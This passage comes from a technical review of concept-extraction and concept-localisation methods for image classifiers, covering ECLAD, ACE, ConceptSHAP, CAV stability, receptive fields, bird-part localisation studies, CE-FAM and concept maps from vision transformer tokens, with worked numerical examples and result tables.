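The deepest layer also tends to dominate the sensitivities. In a simplified VGG16 without offsets, doubling any layer's activations would double the class score, so the products of gradient and activation, summed over a whole map, would equal the class score in every layer. The last map spreads this total over 49 positions and the map from the second block over 3,136, so the average contribution per pixel is 64 times larger in the last map. Of the four layers used in the experiments, the last would supply 64/85, or 75 per cent, of the average sensitivity.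 Real networks have offsets, so this is only a rough estimate.

### What interpolation and scale do to the outline

Neighbouring positions in VGG16's last map are 32 pixels apart. If a channel has the value 0 at one position, which shows background, and 8 at the next, which shows an object, bilinear interpolation makes the values between them rise linearly. With k-means centres at 0 and 8, the border of the mask falls halfway, at 16 pixels, regardless of where the object's edge is.

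An earlier layer can correct this. Suppose one of its channels jumps from 0 to 6 at the object's true edge, 8 pixels along. The centres are now (0, 0) for the background and (8, 6) for the object. At the edge, the descriptor changes from about (2, 0), which is closer to the background centre, to about (2, 6), which is closer to the object centre. The mask's border therefore falls on the true edge.

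The correction depends on the scale of the two layers. If the earlier channel jumped only from 0 to 1, the border would return to within half a pixel of the midpoint. The squared distance between a LAD and a centre is a sum over layers, so layers with many channels or large activations have more influence. If all channels in the five-block example varied equally, the last two blocks would contribute 70 per cent of the squared distance and the first block 4 per cent. If the activations in the third block varied ten times as much as the others, that block would contribute about 95 per cent.

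Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe no scaling between layers and do not test its effect. An analyst could divide each layer's activations by their typical size and by the square root of the layer's number of channels so that all layers start with equal influence, but this would not necessarily give better concepts.

### Varying the layers, clusters and interpolation

The ECLAD paper tests which parts of the design matter by changing one setting at a time for a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121. It illustrates the results with the DenseNet-121, which was trained to distinguish the letters A and B in pictures that also contained several irrelevant symbols.

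With only the earliest of eight candidate layers, ECLAD found edges and colours. The later layers gave concepts for the letters but not for irrelevant symbols such as the plus sign and the asterisk, and the concepts had halos that extended beyond the letters' outlines. Four evenly spaced layers gave separate concepts for the letters and for some of the symbols. Two or three layers were not always enough, because some concepts still showed edges or combined the letter A with the symbol X. With more layers, the halo around the letter B was smaller.

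These results support using several layers, but finding a concept with ECLAD doesn't mean that the network uses it. If a plus sign is missing from the later layers, the network may have detected it early and then discarded it. Adding an early layer brings it back as a concept, so the analyst has to rely on the importance score to judge whether the network uses it.

The number of clusters also changed the concepts. With 5 clusters, ECLAD grouped the plus sign, the asterisk and the X into a single concept, while with 10 it separated them. With 20 it began to divide the B, and with 50 it split the B into its centre and its surroundings. The pieces of the B kept the highest importance scores throughout.

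Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest original value and so creates no gradual transitions, gave much the same concepts as bilinear and bicubic interpolation, but with rougher borders. The choice of interpolation method therefore seems to affect the concepts' outlines more than which concepts ECLAD finds. The researchers judged all these results by inspecting individual runs and didn't report how much the benchmark scores changed.

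### The industrial version

A network has to process each image several times to calculate ECLAD's importance scores. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, propose a score that needs only one evaluation per image. They combine all the class scores y into one number:

g(y) = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²).

For class scores of 3, 1 and 0, the pairwise differences are 2, 3 and 1. Each pair counts twice, so g = √(2 × (4 + 9 + 1)) ≈ 5.3. The method calculates how g changes with each input pixel and adds up the absolute values inside a concept's mask. It then averages these sums over the images that contain the concept and divides each concept's average by the highest average among all concepts.

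According to the industrial paper, the original score required one evaluation for every combination of concept and class. With 20 concepts and 6 classes, that would be 120 per image. In the original ECLAD paper's computational analysis, the importance scores require only one evaluation per class, and the clustering requires one more. This lower number is more plausible, because the gradients for a class can be reused for all concepts. The new score would then reduce the number of evaluations for scoring by a factor of 6 in this example, not 120.

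Unlike ECLAD's score, the new score adds up absolute values, so it can't show which class a concept supports. It also favours large concepts. If the pixels in the earlier example had absolute gradients of 0.8 for the letter and 0.05 for the background, the background would have an importance of 1 and the letter 0.4. ECLAD's average per pixel would rank the letter higher.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues applied the industrial version to three DenseNet-121 classifiers.

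| Images | Classes | Concepts extracted | Most important concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-fibre textiles | 6 | 20 | Punctures, broken threads, missing bindings, bindings 11 mm apart, bindings 22 mm apart |
| Carbon-fibre textiles | 3 | 10 | Folds in two directions, gaps |
| Solar panels | 4 | 10 | Missing panels, broken panels, foreign objects |

The textile classifiers were perfectly accurate on their test images, but this did not show whether they relied on the right features. A human expert confirmed that the concepts matched what an inspector would look for. The masks also helped check the labels. In the carbon-fibre images, the "gap" concept appeared in some pictures labelled as normal, and these did contain gaps of various sizes.

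"Gap" had an importance of only 0.14, even though gaps define one of the three classes, possibly because gaps are narrow and the score adds up gradients over area. Size didn't dominate the scores in general, since most of the remaining concepts, which showed other parts of the images, scored close to zero. The study had no pixel labels and didn't compare ECLAD with another concept method, so it shows that the concepts were plausible to an expert but not that they were complete.

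### A benchmark with labelled components

For the original ECLAD paper, Posada-Moreno and colleagues built synthetic datasets in which they knew the location of every component. Each of the six datasets has two classes of 200 images:

- **AB:** the letter A or the letter B, with a plus sign in every image.
- **ABplus:** the same task with more irrelevant symbols.
- **Big-Small:** a large or a small B.
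- **CO:** the letter C or the letter O.
- **colorGB:** a blue letter, or only green ones.
- **isA:** the letter A or another letter from B to H.

They added two sets of industrial photographs with labelled defects and trained five kinds of network (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG16) with 20 random seeds each. If they ran every combination, each of the three concept methods had 800 networks to explain.

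Concepts are matched with components by comparing their masks. The distance between two masks in an image is the sum of the distances from each pixel of the component to the nearest pixel of the concept, plus the same sum in the other direction. This distance is then averaged over all images.

For example, in a row of pixels, a letter might cover pixels 3 and 4 and a concept might cover pixels 4 and 5. Each sum is 1, so the total distance is 2. If the concept covered pixels 6 and 7 instead, the total would be 10. The usual overlap ratio (shared area divided by combined area) would be 1/3 in the first case and 0 in the second. It would stay at 0 however far apart the masks were, so the distance is more informative when a concept lies next to a component. In CO, one concept marked the gap on the right of the C, where an O would be closed.

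A concept counts as aligned if its nearest component is relevant to the classes and the distance is below a threshold. Representation correctness is the average distance of the aligned concepts with a minus sign in front, so the best possible value is 0. Importance correctness is

(average |importance| of aligned concepts − average |importance| of other concepts) / highest |importance|.

If two aligned concepts score 1.0 and 0.6 and two others score 0.1 each, importance correctness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The best possible value is 1.

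Representation correctness doesn't penalize missing concepts, so a method that locates the B perfectly and never finds the A can still score 0. Importance correctness assumes that the network uses the components its designers intended, but a network can solve AB by checking only for a B. An accurate method would then assign low importance to a concept for "A", and its score would fall. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Repeating the test with many networks doesn't remove it if most of them learn the same shortcut.

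### What the comparison found

The paper plots the combined scores for AB, CO and photographs of leather. In representation correctness, ECLAD was about as good as ACE and consistently better than ConceptSHAP. ACE did better when the relevant component had a clear boundary, as with the solid green B or the leather defects. ECLAD did better with less distinct components, such as the cork-textured A or the right side of the O.

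ECLAD did best overall in importance correctness. It did best in all experiments according to the summary of results, but only for most combinations of dataset and network according to the detailed discussion.

In one ResNet-34 trained on AB, ECLAD found separate concepts for "A", "B" and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign an importance near 0. ACE found "B" and the plus sign but not "A", and it produced several concepts from patches of the same background, some of which it rated as important. Two of ConceptSHAP's concepts showed "B", and none showed "A" or the plus sign. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that preserve the network's predictions, and detecting "B" is enough for that. Its omissions are therefore not necessarily a fault, unless the goal is to list everything the network can distinguish.

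Posada-Moreno and colleagues also applied ECLAD to photographs of retinas and metal castings. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the most important concepts showed tiny bulges in blood vessels (importance score 1.0), fatty deposits (0.8) and thin blood vessels (0.7). For castings, the most important concepts showed defects (1.0) and well-formed inner edges (0.49), while the background scored 0.

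None of the retina concepts specifically showed large haemorrhages, which doctors also look for. The researchers conclude that the network doesn't use every feature a doctor would. But ECLAD extracted only ten concepts, and their tests show that using a small number of clusters can merge different features.

### Why the comparison can't isolate the representation

The ECLAD paper presents its pixel descriptors as an alternative to a single flattened vector. But in its benchmark, ACE uses the output of average pooling, which has no spatial grid to flatten. The benchmark therefore compares pixel descriptors with pooled descriptors of image segments and provides no evidence about flattened activation maps.

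The choice of layer also affects ACE's importance scores. In every architecture except VGG16, only one linear layer follows the pooling, so each CAV has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. The benchmark converts TCAV scores to importance by doubling them and subtracting 1, which gives −1 or 1. The absolute importance of a single CAV is therefore always 1, however little the concept affects the class score.

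ACE averages the TCAV scores over 50 runs with different random images, so a concept has an importance near 0 only if about half of the runs score 1 and the rest score 0. A stable CAV for a patch of background can therefore look as important as one for the letter B. ECLAD's score takes magnitudes into account, which may largely explain its advantage in importance correctness.

The methods also differed in several other ways.

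| | ECLAD | ACE | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector describes | a pixel | an enlarged segment | a position |
| Layers | four | pooled output | the last of ECLAD's four |
| Number of concepts | 10 per network | up to 25 per class | 10 per network |
| Importance | pixel sensitivities | TCAV score | gain in completeness |
| Location | nearest centre | test of each segment | enlarged map, cut off at its mean |

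ACE analysed 20 images per class and ECLAD up to 200, so ACE had fewer examples of each component. The locations are also not fully comparable, because ACE's masks follow the boundaries of its colour-based segments, which suits a solid green letter, while ConceptSHAP's masks depend on the cut-off. If the cut-off is each image's own mean, some pixels will exceed it even in images without the concept, which would increase the measured distance.

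ECLAD was the fastest of the three methods in these experiments and ACE the slowest, mainly because ACE has to segment the images, evaluate every segment and train many linear classifiers. The order could change with more classes, because ECLAD has to evaluate every image again for each class. The researchers recommend ECLAD for fewer than about 20 classes and consider ACE better suited to about 1,000.

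### Changing one thing at a time

A fairer experiment would keep the networks, images, segments, clustering method and number of clusters the same, and move from ACE to ECLAD in small steps. It could start with enlarged segments and flattened activation maps from one convolutional layer. The steps would be:

1. Average each segment's activation map over positions instead of flattening it.
2. Replace the enlarged segments with the average activations inside the same outlines, from one pass over the whole image.
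3. Cluster single positions instead of segments.
4. Add activations from other layers.

The first step would measure the effect of flattening, the second that of cropping and enlarging, the third that of segmentation, and the fourth that of combining layers. ECLAD's importance score needs only masks and gradients, so it could be used at every step. Running the experiment once with letters in random places and once with letters always on the left would also show when flattening helps.

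*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment for CAVs learned from labelled examples. The experiment used the same networks, layers and concept images throughout and changed only how the activation maps were turned into vectors. One version kept the full map, another averaged over positions, and a third averaged over channels, leaving one number per position.

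They tested three image classifiers and three object detectors, training each CAV 15 times with 80 example images per concept. They measured how well the CAVs separated a concept from others with the F1 score, which combines missed examples and false alarms and is at best 1. They also measured how similar in direction the 15 CAVs were, and multiplied the two values to get a stability score. The table shows the results for the last layer they tested in ResNet-50. The F1 score for complete maps follows from the other two values in its row.

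| Vector | F1 score | Similarity between runs | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete map | 0.97 | 0.648 | 0.626 |
| Averaged over positions | 0.960 | 0.869 | 0.834 |
| Averaged over channels | 0.423 | 0.976 | 0.413 |

Averaging over positions made the CAVs much more consistent and barely changed how well they separated the concepts. Averaging over channels gave the most consistent CAVs in this layer but the worst separation. In an early layer of the object detector YOLOv5, averaging over positions improved consistency even more, raising stability from 0.199 for complete maps to 0.732.

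Mikriukov and colleagues recommend averaging over positions by default, with at least 40 to 60 example images per concept. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023) uses pooled CAVs to compare concepts between networks because they are stable, require less computation and do not depend on position.

The concepts in the experiment suit pooling. The classifiers were tested on textures (stripes, zigzags and dots), and the detectors on heads, torsos and legs cut out of photographs and pasted onto random noise, so a concept's usual place in a scene could not help. The experiment also didn't include vectors learned from single positions, and it only tested concepts chosen in advance. It therefore supports pooling over flattening for stable CAVs, but it doesn't show which representation is best for discovering concepts.

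## How far a concept map shows where the evidence lies

When a concept map is laid over a picture, a bright patch on a bird's wing shows that the match with the concept is high at the map position drawn there. The pixels responsible may lie elsewhere in that position's receptive field, so the patch does not prove that the network found the concept in the wing's feathers.

### From a position back to the pixels

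The nominal (full) receptive field grows from layer to layer. In VGG16 it is 100 pixels wide after the fourth pooling step, where neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. Each of the three layers in the fifth block uses filters three positions wide, which adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels. The last pooling step spans two positions and adds 16, so the final width is 100 + 3 × 32 + 16 = 212 pixels.

Only part of a position's receptive field has a noticeable influence on it. The size of this part, the effective receptive field, can be estimated roughly by counting the paths from each pixel to the position, as if all weights in a filter were equal. The paths then spread out like a random walk. Each filter adds two thirds of the squared distance between neighbouring positions to the variance, and each pooling step adds a quarter of it. For VGG16's last map, the variance totals 764, which gives a standard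 deviation of about 28 pixels.

| After pooling step | Distance between positions (pixels) | Nominal width (pixels) | Width of the square with 90% of the paths (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 44 | 26 |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 54 |
| 5 | 32 | 212 | 108 |

In the last row, the effective field covers about a quarter of the nominal one. It is still more than three times as wide as the 32-pixel cell that the position occupies on the map, and less than a fifth of the paths start inside that cell. Trained weights are not equal, so the real shape differs between channels and pictures. An analyst can measure that shape by computing the gradient of one activation with respect to the pixels.

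The receptive fields also overlap heavily. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the central 20 by 20 pixels lie in the nominal receptive field of all 49 positions of VGG16's last map, so a small object there could raise the match at any of them.

Enlarging the map to the size of the picture hides how much of the picture can influence each value. The enlargement places each value at the centre of its receptive field and blends the values in between, as if each value described only the picture at that point. The placement is least accurate at the border. The top left value is placed 16 pixels from the top and left edges, but the pixels that can influence it form a square that extends 122 pixels from those edges and has its centre 61 pixels from them. Adding activations from earlier layers, as ECLAD does, sharpens the outlines but does not shrink the receptive fields of the deep layer.

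Context can also move the brightest spot. Suppose a network has learned that police logos appear on vans, so a nearby tyre raises its response to "police logo". The match is 3 at the logo, all of it due to the logo, and 4 at the tyre, where 2 come from the logo in the receptive field and 2 from the tyre. The map is therefore brightest on the tyre. But covering the logo lowers the total match from 7 to 2, while covering the tyre lowers it only to 5, so most of the evidence is in the logo.

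### Three meanings of "where"

People use concept maps to answer three questions, and each needs its own measurement.

| Question | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| Where is the concept visible in the picture? | Overlap with hand-drawn masks, or distance from a marked point |
| Where does the network represent the concept? | Classifiers trained on single positions and tested on new pictures |
| Where does the concept affect the output? | Covering parts of the picture, or gradients at single positions |

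A concept map can have low overlap with a mask and still represent the network accurately, because the mask records what a person can see. If the network encodes "dog" at positions on the grass beside the dog, an accurate map of its activations should be bright there. To check this, an analyst could train a classifier on activations from grass positions only, to distinguish lawns with a dog nearby from empty ones. If the lawns are otherwise alike and the classifier does better than chance on new pictures, the network represents the dog outside its outline.

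Neither test shows that the output depends on the concept. Contribution maps use gradients to address this, but they locate the effect on the activation map and don't trace it back to the pixels. Covering part of the image tests the pixels directly. The analyst has to choose which output to measure, since the concept score and the class score can respond differently. The cover itself can also affect the output, so the result is meaningful only when compared with the results of covering other parts of the image.

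### How often pooled CAVs find the right body part

Marked points are easier to collect than masks. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used the body parts marked in the CUB bird pictures to test a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each named concept and then predicts the class from these scores. The post-hoc version keeps the trained network unchanged, computes the scores with CAVs, and trains only the last step, from scores to classes.

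Aysel and his co-authors used a ResNet-18 trained on CUB. For each of 112 concepts, they trained a pooled CAV with a linear SVM on around 100 examples, then applied it at every position of the last activation map to get a presence map. They checked whether the centre of the relevant body part fell within the map's brightest region. They left out 23 concepts that belong to no particular part, such as overall size.

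The table shows the results for the concept that contributed most to each prediction. The last column gives the hit rate of a region chosen at random.

| Share of the picture counted as bright | Hits | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps did only slightly better than chance. A fixed region in the middle of the picture would be a stricter baseline than chance, because birds are usually near the centre. Many maps were bright over a large area. In a picture of a nuthatch, the bright region for "grey leg" covered the whole body. In another picture, the bright region for "blue crown" was near the leg.

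Pictures that didn't show the concept could explain some of the failure, but not much. The concept ranked as most important was present in only 49.3 per cent of the test pictures, and the location score, as defined, doesn't exclude pictures without it. When Aysel and colleagues instead picked the concept with the highest raw score, it was present in 84.3 per cent of the pictures, but the hit rate for the smallest region rose only to 14.9 per cent.

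The coarse grid probably contributes, since a twelfth of a 7 by 7 map is about four positions, and a bird's leg can be narrower than one position. Training also matters, because a CAV learned from pooled vectors only has to separate pictures with grey legs from pictures without them, and it can do that using any feature that usually accompanies grey legs.

This study is more relevant to TCAV than the other study of bottleneck models discussed here, because its network was trained without concept labels and its CAVs are ordinary pooled ones. Only the choice of the most important concept depends on the bottleneck. The results don't cover flattened CAVs or apply to ACE, which takes its locations from image segments.

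### A network with small receptive fields

If wide receptive fields were the main obstacle, a network without them should produce accurate maps. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* with BagNet-33, in which every position depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, so they still share 25 of their 33 columns. But only pixels within 16 pixels of a patch's centre, horizontally and vertically, can influence the corresponding position.

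They trained this network as a concept bottleneck model. For each concept, it compares a learned vector with the activations at every position and takes the highest match as the concept's score. Training used labels for whole pictures, with no information about location. One version used class-level labels, which are the same for every picture of a species, and the other used instance-level labels, which an annotator recorded for each picture.

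To test the locations, the researchers measured the distance from the centre of the best-matching patch to the marked body part, and counted less than 34 pixels as a hit. The main text defines this limit as 15 per cent of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but the appendix formula uses 15 per cent of the picture's width. They tested only pictures in which the concept was present, the part was visible and the network had predicted the concept. The share of hits, called PCK@0.15, was 0.42 with class-level labels and 0.48 with instance-level labels, and varied widely between body parts.

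| Body part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7 per cent of the picture, so a random point would have done about as well or better for tails and legs. With class-level labels, the network often predicted concepts such as wing colour from the head. If all pictures of a species have the same labels, any feature that identifies the species also predicts all its concepts, and the head identifies a bird's species well. Instance-level labels weakened this shortcut, but the best match for a concept such as "yellow wing" was closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

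Saralajew and colleagues also blurred body parts in the version with class-level labels, whose concept scores run from −1 to 1. Blurring the body part named in a concept lowered that concept's score by 0.437 on average. Blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by about 0.28, nearly two thirds as much, while a random blur lowered it by about 0.08. The network therefore relied on the bird rather than the background, but it often used the wrong body part.

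The comparison model was a concept embedding model, a type of bottleneck model that also keeps a longer vector for each concept. It used a ResNet-18, which has much larger receptive fields. Blurring the part that a concept names lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a random blur lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. It therefore affected the class score much more than the concept's score.

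In another experiment, the researchers changed the size of the receptive field. They trained networks only to predict concepts, then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores.

| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
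| BagNet-17 | 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

Predicting species from the correct instance-level labels allows only about 37 per cent accuracy. The ResNet-50's concept scores must therefore contain information that the labels don't, and Saralajew and colleagues attribute most of it to context outside a local patch. Some of this information may be legitimate, such as the exact shade of a wing. The networks differ in more than their receptive fields, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of receptive field size. It does show a drawback of small patches, which cannot contain a whole pattern or shape.

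The networks in the audit learned the concepts from labels during training, whereas TCAV and ACE analyse classifiers trained without concept labels. The audit is therefore only indirect evidence about either method.

### Whole objects, parts and colours

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) tested a wider range of concepts, using masks instead of marked points. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small branch. The branch averages the activation maps of several layers over positions, joins the averages, and learns to map them to CLIP's vector for the same picture. CLIP also produces vectors for text, so the method can score any concept that can be put into words by taking the dot product of the branch's output and the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a wheel".

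To locate the concept, CE-FAM uses the formula of Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method. It averages the gradient of the concept score over positions to get one weight per channel, sums the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. In the last layer, the branch receives only channel averages, so the gradient is already the same at every position. The same vector of channel weights applies across the whole map, but unlike a CAV, it can vary from picture to picture.

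Scoring such maps against masks raises a problem of scale. If a mask covers half the picture and an analyst marks a random half, the usual overlap ratio is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. For a mask of 2 per cent and a random region of the same size, it is about 0.01. Kuroki and Yamasaki therefore calculate this overlap for many brightness thresholds, take the area under the resulting curve, and rescale it:

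normalized region accuracy = (area for the map − area for a random map) / (area for a perfect map − area for a random map).

For areas of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A map counts as a hit if its accuracy exceeds 0.5. The table shows the share of hits for a ResNet-50 on Broden images. The comparison method, CLIP-Dissect, represents a concept by a single channel instead of a weighted sum.

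| Type of concept | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.436 | 0.215 |
| Parts | 0.185 | 0.113 |
| Colours | 0.114 | 0.270 |
| Materials | 0.255 | 0.198 |
| Average | 0.247 | 0.199 |

Combining channels helped with everything except colours, for which a single channel was better. But these figures are optimistic, because both methods could propose up to four maps and the evaluation kept whichever fitted the mask best. When each method's own selection was used instead, the averages fell to 0.149 and 0.105. CE-FAM's maps were much better on the ImageNet-S collection, with a share of hits of 0.744. The concepts there were the ImageNet classes themselves. Training a classifier to name these objects encourages it to represent them clearly, and a coarse map is better suited to objects that fill much of the picture.

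These scores measure where a concept is visible. CE-FAM estimates the concept's effect on the class separately, by replacing the highest-weighted channels and recording how far the class score falls. This changes the channels' averages over the whole picture, so the result isn't specific to the highlighted region. In one example, though, Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the region itself. The network had mistaken an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and "yellow" counted strongly against the correct class. Covering the yellow regions corrected the error.

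CE-FAM's classifier makes its predictions without using the concept scores, so CE-FAM is not a concept bottleneck model. It is still indirect evidence about TCAV and ACE. Its weights come from a branch trained to imitate CLIP, so a poor map can reflect CLIP's weaknesses as well as the classifier's. Kuroki and Yamasaki note that CLIP tends to favour prominent features over fine details.

### Maps made from transformer patches

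Vision transformers keep a vector, called a token, for each patch of the picture, and their scores can also depend on a concept's position. An analyst can apply a concept vector to every token and arrange the matches in a grid, so masks, probes and covering all work as before. The receptive field differs because attention updates each token with a weighted sum of information from all the others, so a token can depend on the whole picture from the first layer onwards. Path counting therefore no longer gives a reason to expect the central pixels to dominate.

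*The SuperActivator Mechanism* models this mixing for a part of the network whose attention follows a single concept. If sᵢ is the match of token i, one step changes it to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where λ sets the strength of the update, and the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) and add up to 1 for each token i. Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.5, and ten tokens have the matches 2, 1 and eight zeros. After one step, the matches are about 2.97, 1.57 and eight times 0.30. The gap between the top two tokens has grown by 39 per cent, and the gap between the second and the rest by 27 per cent. The strongest tokens stand out more, but the eight background tokens now also match a concept that was absent from their patches.

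To account for this leakage, the paper takes its background tokens only from pictures that don't contain the concept anywhere. In photographs with labelled surfaces and materials, only about 40 per cent of the tokens on a concept scored higher than 98 per cent of these background tokens, even in the best layer. A dark patch on the map is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, and a moderately bright patch can also mislead. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog.

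The few tokens that matched a concept most strongly were a more reliable sign of its presence than the average over all tokens. For Llama 3.2, a model that processes images and text, detecting concepts in photographs from the COCO dataset by the highest match alone gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average.

To locate a concept in a picture, the paper also averages the vectors of the strongest tokens, those above a threshold, and uses this local average as the target in place of the global concept vector. Attribution methods then estimate which patches make the picture's tokens similar to the target. One method, LIME, hides different parts of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in similarity. The table gives F1 scores against the masks for LIME and for direct maps, which show how closely each token matches the target. The concept vectors come from linear classifiers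 in Llama 3.2.

| Pictures | Direct map, global vector | Direct map, local average | LIME, global vector | LIME, local average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pascal | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The local average improved LIME's maps in all three rows, but by only 0.01 in two of them. Across the paper's six main datasets, it matched or improved the attribution maps in 96 per cent of the combinations tested. For direct maps, which are closest to the concept maps made from convolutional layers, the global vector was better in every row. A likely reason is that the average of a few tokens includes everything those tokens encode, while a classifier's weights emphasise what separates the concept from other content. The comparison excludes pictures with no token above the threshold, in which the network barely responded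 to the concept.

It is easier to apply the same measurements to transformers and convolutional networks than to explain both by the same mechanism. CE-FAM treats a transformer's tokens as an activation map, and when it was limited to a single map on Broden, its share of hits was 0.193 for the transformer and 0.149 for the ResNet-50. The highest match in a map may also indicate a concept's presence better than the average does in a convolutional network, but the transformer results can't establish this because convolutional layers have no attention to widen the gaps between strong matches.
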